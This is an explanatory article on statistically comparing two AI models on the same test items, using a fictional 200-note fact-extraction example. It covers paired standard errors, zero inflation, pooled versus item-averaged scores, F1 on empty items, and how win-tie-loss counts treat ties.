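# Comparing two AI models item by item: paired tests, effect sizes and win-tie-loss counts

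## Two models, many small items and mostly zero scores

To compare two AI models item by item, developers run both on the same test cases and analyze the difference between their scores on each one. They do this to choose between two products or to find out whether a new variant of a model improves on the old one. Each test case, such as a question, a short note or a function to write, is called an *item*. A model's score on one item is its *per-item score*, which here is always between 0 and 1. The *paired difference* is model B's score on an item minus model A's score on the same item, so it is positive where B did better.

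*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual industry practice as printing the best average in bold, often without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. That check is hard when the items are small and the models fail most of them. Most of the paired differences are then zero, so the result depends on a few dozen items, and several respectable methods applied to the same table give different answers about how strong the result is.

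### Two hundred short notes

Suppose two models each read 200 short notes. Each note contains two facts, such as a date and an amount of money, and the model has to find both. It scores 0 for finding neither, 0.5 for one and 1 for both. The counts in the table below are fictional. Each cell shows the number of notes with that pair of scores.

| | B scores 0 | B scores 0.5 | B scores 1 | All notes, by A's score |
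|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 0 | 110 | 18 | 8 | 136 |
| A scores 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 8 | 29 |
| A scores 1 | 7 | 3 | 25 | 35 |
| All notes, by B's score | 123 | 36 | 41 | 200 |

We write each cell as (A score, B score). The 18 in the top row is in cell (0, 0.5), which means that A found nothing and B found one fact on 18 notes.

Model A earned half a point on 29 notes and a full point on 35, which makes 49.5 points and an average of 49.5 / 200 = 0.2475. Model B earned 36 halves and 41 full points, 59 in all, for an average of 0.295. The difference, B minus A, is 0.0475, or 19 more facts out of 400. (Because every note holds exactly two facts, the average per note and the pooled share of facts found coincide here, which they need not do when notes differ in size.)

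The diagonal of the table contains the *ties*, the 150 notes (110 + 15 + 25) on which both models scored the same. B's 34 wins (18 + 8 + 8) are above the diagonal, and its 16 losses (6 + 7 + 3) are below it. B's lead therefore comes from 50 of the 200 notes, and mostly from those where the scores differ by half a point. B leads 26 to 9 on those notes, but only 8 to 7 on the notes where one model found both facts and the other found neither. A method that gives a full-point gap more weight than a half-point gap will therefore measure B's lead differently from one that only counts wins and losses.

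### Where the ties and the zeros come from

Each note contains only two facts, so there are only three possible scores, and two models will often tie by chance. If we randomly shuffled B's 200 scores against A's, about 96 of the notes would still be ties. The other 54 or so ties in the table reflect the models' tendency to succeed and fail on the same notes. If each note contained fifty facts, there would be 51 possible scores and far fewer exact ties among the notes on which the models found any facts.

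The large number of zeros has a different cause. If every fact in every note were equally hard, and A found each one independently with a probability of 0.2475, A would score 0 on about 113 notes, 0.5 on 74 and 1 on 12. In the table, A scores 0 on 136 notes. Data with many more scores of exactly zero than an ordinary smooth distribution would give are called *zero-inflated*.

Statisticians have a standard model for this shape, which they developed for counts of things such as insects in a field. As *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* sets it out, zeros have two origins. *Structural* zeros come from cases that could not have produced anything else, and *sampling* zeros come from cases that could have, but by chance did not. If π is the share of structural zeros and p(y) is the ordinary distribution that governs the remaining cases, then

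P(score = 0) = π + (1 − π) p(0), and P(score = y) = (1 − π) p(y) for every y above 0.

Suppose model A can't find either fact in 130 of the 200 notes, and finds each fact in the other 70 with a probability of about 0.71. It will then miss both facts by chance in 6 of the 70, find one in 29 and find both in 35. Together with the 130 notes, these counts reproduce A's row totals exactly.

The zero-inflated model fits exactly because it has two adjustable numbers and the data have only two free proportions, so the fit is little evidence that 130 notes really are beyond A. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms*, a 2014 paper about genetically modified crops, points out that many zeros do not by themselves call for a zero-inflated model. A smooth spread of difficulty can fit nearly as well. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the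 rates at which models answer each question correctly in real test sets are fitted well by a U-shaped curve, the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution with p equal to the model's average score. On that curve, most questions have a success rate near 0 or 1. With A's average of 0.2475, it predicts 132 zeros, 37 halves and 31 full scores, against 136, 29 and 35 in the table, without any structural zeros. (Wang does add some to improve the fit, since there are questions that every model fails.) One run over the notes cannot separate the two explanations, so "zero-inflated" is best read as a description of the scores, not as a claim that some notes are beyond A. Running the models again would help, because a model should eventually find a fact in a note that is only difficult.

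### What the notes are a sample of

B scored 0.0475 higher than A on these 200 notes, with these outputs. A statistical test is needed only if the 200 notes are treated as a sample from a larger set, because the difference could then be due to which notes happened to be sampled.

Miller's framework treats the questions in a test as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, and the average score as an estimate of how the model would do over all of them. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance over the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate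 of generalized accuracy also includes the uncertainty about which questions ended up in the test. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two but wants the choice stated. Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely the right target, and gives as exceptions a driving-knowledge test with published questions and a set of important open problems that someone simply wants solved.

Hardly anyone draws test items at random from a list of all possible items; most people use the notes they have. If all 200 notes come from one office, the natural population is that office's notes, and applying the result to other offices is a judgement that no formula supports. Non-parametric tests, which don't assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, have the same problem. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that these methods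 also depend on random sampling or randomization.

Wang gives a small example of how much the draw of items can matter. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52 of the same 100, and their correct answers overlap no more than chance would produce. If A has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its total will vary from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of 5, which is well above B's lead of two questions.

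The *standard error* estimates how much an average would vary across new sets of items of the same size. It equals the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores scatter, divided by the square root of the number of items. A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.388, so the standard error of A's average is 0.388 / √200 = 0.027. For B, the standard deviation is 0.405 and the standard error is 0.029. A common shortcut, √(average × (1 − average) / n), is correct only when a model gets each item either entirely right or entirely wrong. Miller notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used it for fractional scores, where it tends to overstate the standard error. For A it would give 0.031.

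The usual 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.194 to 0.301 for A and 0.239 to 0.351 for B. The intervals overlap a good deal, and a reader who saw only them might well dismiss B's lead as noise.

A formal test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that there is no difference. For the notes, it could be that the two models have the same average score over the whole population. A *p-value* measures how poorly the data fit that hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the actual one. A p-value of 0.03 for the notes would mean that if the models had the same population average and every other assumption held, about three samples in a hundred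 would show a gap at least as large as the one in the table.

A p-value of 0.03 would be calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so it would not mean that they have a 3% chance of being equal. It would not measure the size of B's lead either, because with enough items even a trivial lead produces a small p-value. A large p-value does not show that two models are equal. Greenland and colleagues observe that it often shows only that the data are not enough to distinguish between many competing hypotheses. They also insist that a p-value tests all of its assumptions together, so a small one may come from a real difference between the models or from an analyst who tried five methods and published the most favorable result.

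The definition doesn't specify which "summary" to use. It could be the average difference, the number of wins, or a total based on ranks. Each has its own version of "no difference" and its own p-value, so one table can yield several p-values without anyone making a mistake.

### What pairing buys

Wang uses school exams to explain why pairing helps. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the gap, so the same ten points are stronger evidence that one student is better.

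The algebra is short. On any one note, the paired difference departs from its average by B's departure minus A's departure. Squaring this gives B's squared departure plus A's squared departure, minus twice the product of the two. Averaging over the notes turns it into

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to do well or badly on the same notes. An analyst who treats the score lists as unrelated sets it to zero.

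For the notes, Var(A) is 0.1507 and Var(B) is 0.1638. The covariance calculation starts by multiplying the two scores on each note and adding up the products. The 25 notes on which both models scored 1 contribute 25, the 15 on which both scored 0.5 contribute 3.75, and the 11 with one half and one full score contribute 5.5, for a total of 34.25. Two unrelated lists with the same averages would give, on average, 200 × 0.2475 × 0.295 = 14.60. Dividing the difference of 19.65 by n − 1 = 199 gives a covariance of 0.0987.

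| | Variance of one difference | Divided by 200 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists treated as unrelated | 0.1507 + 0.1638 = 0.3145 | 0.001573 | 0.040 |
| Lists paired by note | 0.3145 − 2 × 0.0987 = 0.1171 | 0.000585 | 0.024 |

B's lead is 0.0475 with or without pairing. That is 1.2 standard errors above zero using the larger, unpaired standard error, and close to 2 using the smaller, paired one. Without pairing, an evaluator would have to give each model its own set of about 540 notes to get the same precision as the paired comparison.

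When the two variances are about equal, the share of the variance that pairing removes is roughly the correlation between the two lists of scores. For the notes that correlation is 0.63, and pairing removes 63% of the variance. (Miller's worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the saving at a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. That looks like a slip, since the formula gives 1/12, a saving of half.)

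The correlation of 0.63 comes from fictional data, but real models seem to behave similarly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models made rough numerical estimates, and the average errors of two models on the same question correlated at 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflate that figure, and measures less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,485 pairs of models from HELM, a public collection of language-model evaluations. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed on the answer at a baseline rate of about 60%, and having the same developer added only two percentage points. This evidence is less direct, because two models can do badly on the same items without giving the same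 wrong answers.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports that, for human ratings of English–German machine translation, an unpaired design had higher variance than a paired one in every case, by 128% on average. For the notes, the increase would be 169%. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing cuts the standard error from 6 to 4 percentage points for models that solve about half the problems. The lead a model needs for a p-value below 0.05 then falls from 11 points to 8. Wang also offers a rule of thumb, based on more than a hundred thousand model pairs, that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's average. This roughly holds for the notes, where the standard error is 0.024 for the paired difference and 0.027 for one model's average.

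Pairing can also bring almost no benefit. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares each vision model's results on original and altered versions of the same images. Under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance. Under the most extreme alterations, the two were nearly equal because the models' correctness on the altered images hardly varied. Pairing would likewise gain nothing on the notes if A failed every one, since a list of identical scores has no covariance with anything. Pairing can still help when most scores are zero, as long as both models succeed on some of the same items.

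This analysis depends on keeping each note's two scores matched, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) requires the data record to preserve that pairing. The totals in the margins of the table, 136, 29 and 35 for A and 123, 36 and 41 for B, are not enough to recover it. They fit the 34 wins and 16 losses above, but they also fit a table in which B beats A by half a point on 19 notes and never loses. Both tables have the same averages, 0.2475 for A and 0.295 for B, but in the second the standard error would be 0.010 and B's lead would be beyond serious doubt.

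## Choosing what to compare: average per item, share of items won or pooled total

On the 200 notes, B has the higher average score, wins more notes than it loses and finds more facts in total. These three results agree partly because every note contains two facts. If the number of facts varied between notes, B could have the higher average score while A found more facts in total. An evaluator therefore has to choose which quantity to compare before testing whether the difference could be due to chance, and preferably before seeing any scores.

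### Three quantities and their formulas

Number the items from 1 to n, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of A and B on item i. The *item average*, or macro-average, is the mean of a model's per-item scores, and B's lead on it is

(1/n) Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ),

which is 0.0475 for the notes. Every item has the same weight, 1/n. This is the quantity for someone who wants to know how much better B will do per note on future notes like these.

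The *share of items won* is W / n, where W is the number of items where bᵢ > aᵢ. B wins 34 / 200 = 17% of the notes and A wins 16 / 200 = 8%. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by a full point. The remaining 75% are ties, and evaluators disagree about how to count them, as the next section explains. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, treat a tie as half a win for each side, which would give B 54.5% and A 45.5%.

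The *pooled score*, or micro-average, ignores the boundaries between items. If item i contains mᵢ facts and a model finds tᵢ of them, its pooled score is

Σ tᵢ / Σ mᵢ = Σ (mᵢ / M) × (tᵢ / mᵢ), where M is the total number of facts.

As the right-hand side shows, the pooled score is also an average of the per-item scores tᵢ / mᵢ, but it weights each item in proportion to its size. When all items are the same size, the two averages are equal. Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, point out an example from a contest for systems that pick relevant tweets out of a stream. Each user profile covers the same number of days, so micro- and macro-averages over profiles and days are identical.

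"Macro" is ambiguous. In work on classification, it usually means an average over *classes*, the categories a system has to tell apart. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a system correctly classifies 80 of 100 cases from three classes. Micro recall is 80.0%, but macro recall is 74.4%, because the system recognizes only half of the cases in one class. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) uses "macro" or "per label" for the average over classes and "per instance" for the average over examples. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) instead describes macro-averaging as an average over individual test items.

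For the notes, "macro recall" might mean the average over 200 notes or the average of recall on dates and recall on amounts. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found that in many papers researchers rank systems by a macro metric without saying clearly what they expect it to measure. They often justify the choice by saying little more than that the classes are unbalanced.

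### One long note reverses the pooled result

Now add one long note with 60 facts to the 200 short ones. A finds 50 of the 60 and B finds 25.

| 201 notes | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 149 / 460 = 0.324 | 143 / 460 = 0.311 | −0.013 |
| Item average | 0.250 | 0.296 | +0.045 |
| Notes won | 17 | 34 | +17 |

B is 19 facts ahead on the short notes and 25 behind on the long one, so it is six behind overall. The long note has 60 / 460 = 13% of the weight in the pooled score but only 1 / 201 = 0.5% in the item average, where it reduces B's lead from 0.0475 to 0.045. In the count of wins and losses, it adds one loss for B.

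The pooled score is the right one if every fact has the same value wherever it appears. A company that wants to move the contents of these 201 notes into a database, and would pay the same for each entry, gets six more entries from A. The item average would mislead the company, because a fact in a short note adds 1/2 to that note's score and a fact in the long note adds only 1/60. The item average is the better choice if each note is a different customer's file and each customer cares how well the model reads their own, because one customer with a long file should not outweigh thirty with short ones.

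Even when the pooled score is the right measure, it is not enough on its own. Someone who sees only 0.324 and 0.311 can't tell that one note carries 13% of the weight, or that removing it would put the other model ahead. Recomputing the score without the largest items takes a few seconds and would reveal this.

The pooled score also doesn't show how results vary across items. B could reach 143 out of 460 by finding about three facts in ten in every part of the collection, but it actually finds everything in 41 notes and nothing in 123. The difference would probably matter a lot to a user who has to check the output by hand, because the 41 notes need no correction and the 123 have to be read from scratch.

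Finally, the pooled scores don't show how much independent evidence there is. The 60 facts in the long note come from one document, with one layout and one author, so a model that misreads the layout may miss dozens of them together. The denominator of 460 can therefore mislead readers into assuming 460 independent trials. Wrongly treating all 920 results (460 for each model) as independent gives a standard error of the difference of √(0.219/460 + 0.214/460) = 0.031.

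Treating the note as the independent unit gives a larger number. Let D be the pooled difference, −0.013, and for each note compute

eᵢ = (facts B found − facts A found) − D × mᵢ,

which is how far the note departs from the overall difference. The standard error of D is then approximately √(n/(n − 1) × Σ eᵢ²) / M. For the 201 notes it is 0.057, nearly twice the naive figure and more than four times A's lead. The long note alone supplies 86% of the sum of squares. That makes even 0.057 a rough figure, because a single long note is no basis for estimating how much long notes vary. (A later section describes a test for pooled scores that swaps the two models' results note by note and so keeps each note's facts together.)

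A's pooled lead is therefore accurate for these 201 notes but is weak evidence about which model would lead on a new set. To learn which model is better on long notes, the evaluator would need more long notes.

### Precision, recall and F1

The scores so far measure *recall*, the share of the facts in a note that the model found. Recall doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model could raise it by reporting every date and number on the page. Evaluators therefore usually also measure *precision*, the share of the reported facts that are correct.

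For item i, let tpᵢ (true positives) be the number of correct facts the model reported, fpᵢ (false positives) the number of wrong ones, and fnᵢ (false negatives) the number it missed. Then

- precision: Pᵢ = tpᵢ / (tpᵢ + fpᵢ)
- recall: Rᵢ = tpᵢ / (tpᵢ + fnᵢ)
- F1: F1ᵢ = 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ) = 2tpᵢ / (2tpᵢ + fpᵢ + fnᵢ).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. A model that reports one of a note's two facts and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 2/3. If it also reports a wrong fact, its precision and F1 both drop to 0.5.

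The item average of F1 is (1/n) Σ F1ᵢ. The pooled versions use the same formulas with the counts summed over all items first:

- pooled precision: Σ tpᵢ / Σ (tpᵢ + fpᵢ)
- pooled recall: Σ tpᵢ / Σ (tpᵢ + fnᵢ)
- pooled F1: 2 Σ tpᵢ / (2 Σ tpᵢ + Σ fpᵢ + Σ fnᵢ).

When notes are of equal size, the item average and the pooled score are the same for recall, but not necessarily for F1. If neither model ever reports a wrong fact on the 200 short notes, a recall of 1/2 on a note becomes an F1 of 2/3, and the average F1 is 0.272 for A and 0.325 for B. The pooled F1 is much higher, at 2 × 99 / (2 × 99 + 301) = 0.397 for A and 236 / 518 = 0.456 for B. This is because a note on which a model reports nothing scores zero in the item average but does not lower the model's perfect precision in the pooled calculation.

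A more troubling difference appears when a model guesses. Suppose B reports two wrong facts on each of the 123 notes where it finds no correct ones, 246 in total, while A outputs nothing when it has no answer. B's F1 on each of those notes was already zero, so its item average stays at 0.325, still ahead of A's. Its pooled F1 falls to 236 / 764 = 0.309, well below A's 0.397. When most scores are zero, an average of per-item F1 scores therefore doesn't penalize most of the wrong facts a model could produce. An evaluator who uses it should also report how many wrong facts each model produced.

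Some authors calculate F1 a third way, by averaging precision and recall over the items and then combining the two averages. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, compare all three methods on the results of a text classifier. They use the four folds of a cross-validation, which are portions of the data that take turns as the test set, but the arithmetic is the same for items. The classifier found 14 of 15 positive cases and raised 19 false alarms, 18 of them in two of the folds. The average of the four F1 scores was 69%, the F1 of the averaged precision and recall was 73%, and the F1 from summed counts was 58%.

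*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares two methods that are both called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores, and the other computes F1 from average precision and average recall. The paper proves that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. In one example, a classifier has high precision and tiny recall on one class, and the reverse on the other. Its F1 is 0.02 on both classes, but its precision and recall each average about 0.5, so the F1 computed from those averages is also about 0.5. The two methods can also rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores. This also suits paired comparisons better, because neither the F1 of the averages nor the pooled F1 gives each item the score needed to calculate item-by-item differences or count wins.

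The choice of metric also affects which answers a model should report. Suppose a system attaches a well-calibrated probability to each possible answer, so that answers it rates at 30% are correct 30% of the time. Lipton and colleagues show that it maximizes F1 by reporting every answer whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can attain. If that best F1 is 0.40, it should report every answer with at least a 20% chance of being right. A system with no information at all should report everything. Two models with equally good probabilities could therefore get different F1 scores just because the instructions led one of them to report fewer answers. Anyone who picks the metric after the runs may be measuring that effect of the instructions.

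### Notes with nothing to find

Some notes may contain neither a date nor an amount. If the model correctly reports nothing, tp, fp and fn are all zero and F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. If it reports one false fact, fp is 1 and F1 is 0. Recall is undefined on every such note, whatever the model reports, and precision is undefined on every note where the model reports nothing.

Software fills these gaps and may not flag that it has done so. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, reports the same undefined precision as 0, 1 or "not a number", depending on one option. In another of its examples, macro F1 is 0.667 if a class that never occurs is left out and 0.444 if it is included with a score of zero.

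We can see how the choice affects a paired comparison by adding 40 empty notes to the original 200. Suppose A reports nothing on 36 of them and B on only 20, which is plausible if B finds more facts partly because it answers more readily. Both models report nothing on 18 of the empty notes, and both report a made-up fact on 2. As before, neither reports anything wrong on the original 200.

| Treatment of the 40 empty notes | Average F1, A | Average F1, B | Zeros, A | Zeros, B | B's wins, ties, losses |
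|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence scores 1, an invention 0 | 0.376 | 0.354 | 140 | 143 | 36, 170, 34 |
| Every empty note scores 0 | 0.226 | 0.271 | 176 | 163 | 34, 190, 16 |
| All empty notes left out | 0.272 | 0.325 | 136 | 123 | 34, 150, 16 |

Scoring silence as 1 gives A the higher average, while B still wins two more notes than it loses. The other treatments favor B on both measures. Scoring every empty note 0 for both models makes each one a tie, so the wins and losses are the same as when those notes are left out. The 40 extra ties reduce B's average lead from 0.053 to 0.044 and make the data look more zero-inflated than the models' performance on real facts justifies.

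In the table, "left out" means dropping a note for both models because it contains nothing to find. A program that drops each undefined score separately would remove 36 notes from A's list and 20 from B's. The averages would then cover different sets of notes, and A would get no credit for reporting nothing on more of them. Dropping a score because precision is undefined is even worse when there was something to find. In Forman and Scholz's example, a classifier reported nothing on a fold with four positive cases, so it missed all four. The count formula gives an F1 of zero for that fold, but skipping it raised the average F1 from 67% to 89%.

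Under the pooled F1's built-in rule for empty notes, correctly returning no facts adds nothing to any of its three sums, while each invented fact adds a false positive. If the models in the example invent only one fact at a time, A's pooled F1 falls from 0.397 to 0.394 and B's from 0.456 to 0.439. B still leads, although it invents facts on half of the empty notes.

Benchmarks differ in how they score empty answers. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) gives a score of 1 when both the correct answer and the prediction are empty and 0 when only one of them is. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from business documents, gives a model credit for correctly leaving a single field blank but not for correctly returning an empty list of records.

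The tweet contests at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, show how much the rule can matter. On some days no relevant tweets appeared for a given user, so a good system should have sent nothing. In 2015 a system scored 1 for such a "silent day" if it sent no tweets and 0 if it sent any. Tan, Lin and colleagues report in *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (2016) that a system that never sent anything would have scored 0.2471, and that most of the real systems did not beat that score. When they rescored all the entries with 0 for every silent day, they saw no discernible relationship between the old scores and the new ones.

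Tan and colleagues think both rules are defensible. Rewarding silence makes sense because users don't want too many notifications. But a user can't know that there was nothing to send that day, and so can't tell a correct silence from a missed tweet. Without studies of real users, they saw no way to decide which metric was closer to what people want, and reported both.

Hubert and colleagues describe a third rule, which takes 0.1 off a perfect score for each unwanted tweet on a silent day. Their worked example follows two systems over five periods, and on a recall-like measure it produces every possible ranking:

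| Rule for a silent period | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 whatever the system sends | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 for sending nothing, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1, minus 0.1 per unwanted tweet | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The organizers dropped the first rule in 2017 and moved their main precision measure from the second to the third. Under the second and third rules, a score depends on how many silent periods the test contains. In *EveTAR* (2017), a collection of Arabic tweets, an always-silent system scored higher on a subset with fewer relevant tweets. On the 240 notes, a model that never answered would average 40 / 240 = 0.167 under the rule that rewards silence, and adding more empty notes would raise its score.

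The simplest solution is to report the two groups separately. *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) does this, with one F1 for passages that should produce an answer and another for those that should not. For the notes, average F1 is 0.272 for A and 0.325 for B where there is something to find, and A correctly returns nothing on 90% of the empty notes, compared with 50% for B. Any single average would obscure that B does better on notes with something to find but returns false findings on far more of the empty ones.

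This requires knowing which items are really empty, and people can disagree about that. In *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a question-answering benchmark that uses average F1 per example as its main score, three annotators look for each answer. A question counts as unanswerable only if at least two of them find nothing. If one were enough, a model could get credit for giving no answer whenever a single annotator had missed it.

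### Averages against wins

The item average and the count of wins can disagree even when all the items are the same size and none is empty. In this made-up example, B is slightly better on four items and much worse on the fifth:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

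The mean and the median both favor A, but B wins four items to one. Counting wins makes sense if the better model is the one more likely to score higher on the next item. The share of items won estimates that probability directly, while a single extreme item can make the mean favor the wrong model.

The median resists extreme values, but it fails here because it summarizes each model's scores separately. Shuffling B's scores among the items would change neither the median nor the difference in means. Of the three measures, only the win count depends on which scores are paired, which is why the two tables compared at the end of the previous section had the same averages but different numbers of wins.

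The mean difference and the balance of wins agree on which model is better if the paired differences are spread symmetrically around their center, as in a normal distribution. They can disagree only if the differences are skewed, as with many small gains and a few large losses. The two models' medians agree with them as well if B is better than A by the same amount on every item. Medians have another problem when the data are zero-inflated. Both models score zero on more than half of the 200 notes, so both medians are zero and can't show which model is better.

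Such disagreements are common. A re-evaluation of 296 real comparisons of language-processing systems, covering four tasks and 18 metrics, found that the choice between mean, median and pairwise wins changed which system ranked best in about 30% of them. It recommended the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each system a strength p and sets the probability that B beats A at p_B / (p_A + p_B). With only two systems, this amounts to the share of items won. The 30% figure is good evidence that evaluators need to state and justify their choice, but it can't show that pairwise wins gave the right answer in the disputed cases, since that depends on what "best" means.

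A few large gains can be worth more than many tiny ones, although some of those who favor wins hold that one should rarely trust the mean when it disagrees with the win count. If a score measures something that adds up, such as money saved or facts found, the model with the higher mean delivers more of it over many items, however many it loses. In the five-item example, B gains 0.05 four times and loses 0.60 once, so A's total is 0.40 higher and A is the better choice if the total is what matters.

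Levtsov and Ustalov give a real example of many tiny gains. They compared nine models at classifying 63,812 online comments as toxic or not. On each comment, the model whose confidence was closer to the right answer won the comparison. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy, at 75.4%, but came first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. It only gave confidences of 0 or 1, so whenever it was right it beat every model that answered with, say, 0.97, and these narrow wins outweighed its complete misses. When the researchers rounded all the confidences to 0 or 1, XGBoost dropped to last place, and the correlation between the Bradley–Terry ranking and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93.

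The rounding helps because the mean and the win-loss count can't rank the models differently when every score is 0 or 1. Each win then adds one point to B's lead and each loss subtracts one, so B's average minus A's is (wins − losses) / n. The two rankings can differ only when some scores fall between 0 and 1.

Levtsov and Ustalov also tested the opposite situation, rare large failures. They took the outputs of six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone and appended long random strings to 5% of them. The best system's average edit distance (lower is better) rose from 162 to 273, worse than the undamaged runner-up's 230. But in a Bradley–Terry ranking of all twelve sets of outputs, damaged and undamaged, the best system's damaged outputs ranked second, with about twice the strength of the runner-up's. They conclude that averages tend to underestimate strong models that make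 rare but serious errors. Whether that is an underestimate depends on how much harm an error does. Someone choosing between drafts can throw away one bad text in twenty, but in an automatic payment system, one badly corrupted output in twenty might be the most important fact about the model.

They found that global scores such as accuracy gave more reliable rankings, and that pairwise comparisons were more useful where quality is hard to define, as in text generation. This fits the argument that an average depends on what each score means. If a judge rates essays from 1 to 5, nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. An average treats those steps as equal, while a count of wins needs only the order of the ratings.

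The objection that extreme items distort the mean is also much weaker when scores have fixed limits. A single edit distance can be enormous, but a paired difference between two notes' scores is always between −1 and 1, so changing one note can move the average difference over 200 notes by at most 0.01. The advice to "rarely trust the mean over wins" is therefore too strong when scores are shares of facts found. For these scores, the item average is the better main measure, reported with the win-tie-loss count to show whether the lead comes from many notes or a few.

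In the running example, both measures favor B, mainly because of the notes where the models differ by a single fact. If a date is useless without its amount, half a point is worth nothing, and the evaluator should count only the notes where a model gets both right. A then has 35 such notes and B has 41, so B leads by 0.03 per note, with 16 wins and 10 losses.

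## Counting wins, ties and losses, and testing the count

If the scoring requires a model to find both facts in a note, the number of ties rises from 150 to 174, although the models' outputs stay the same. The win-tie-loss count therefore depends partly on the scoring, so an evaluator has to define a tie before testing whether B's wins outnumber its losses by more than chance would explain.

### What a tie can mean

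The 150 ties on the notes are of three kinds.

| Both models score | Notes | Share of all 200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (joint failure) | 110 | 55% |
| 0.5 (equal partial score) | 15 | 7.5% |
| 1 (joint success) | 25 | 12.5% |

Both models failed on 110 notes, more than half of the total, so the user will need some other method for those notes whichever model they buy. Reading a sample of these notes is worthwhile, because a note with an illegible date or a wrong answer key doesn't test either model. For the 25 notes that both models got right, the user can choose a model by price or speed.

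The 15 equal partial scores are harder to interpret. On some of these notes, A may have found only the date and B only the amount. A user who ran both models would then get both facts, while a user who only needs amounts would count the note as a win for B. An evaluator can identify these notes by scoring each fact separately.

The difference between the models doesn't depend on how many ties are joint successes and how many are joint failures. If the table had 110 joint successes and 25 joint failures instead, A's average would rise from 0.2475 to 0.6725 and B's from 0.295 to 0.72, but B's lead would still be 0.0475, with the same 34 wins and 16 losses and the same p-values. A report that only mentions "150 ties" therefore doesn't show whether both models are usually right or usually wrong.

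Other ties come from the measurement. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that gets the day and month right but the year wrong scores the same as one that returns nothing. A finer scale would break some of the ties among the 110 joint failures. Rounding also creates ties, since 0.846 and 0.853 both become 0.85. *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) reports the statistician K. M. Wittkowski's suggestion that the analysis should depend on what caused the ties. In this view, ties that reflect the phenomenon itself carry no valuable information, but analysts should consider including ties that come from rounding.

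In some evaluations there are no scores at all. A person reads two answers and votes for one of them or calls them equal. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots this way, collected over two million votes in its first year. Its ranking method treated a tie as half a win for each side. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, compare this with two older models of ties. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge perceives a noisy difference in quality and calls a tie when it is smaller than a threshold η. If π_A and π_B are the models' strengths and ν = e^η, then

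P(B wins) = π_B / (π_B + νπ_A) and P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B),

and the remaining probability goes to ties. With a threshold of zero, ν is 1, there are no ties, and this is the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section. Davidson's model instead puts B's wins, A's wins and ties in the proportions π_B : π_A : ν√(π_A π_B).

Both models fitted the Arena votes poorly when they used the same threshold for every pair of chatbots, with errors of more than 10% on ties. Ameli and colleagues instead built each pair's threshold from a contribution by each chatbot, which reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude. This suggests that the gap in quality people will call a tie depends on which two chatbots they are comparing.

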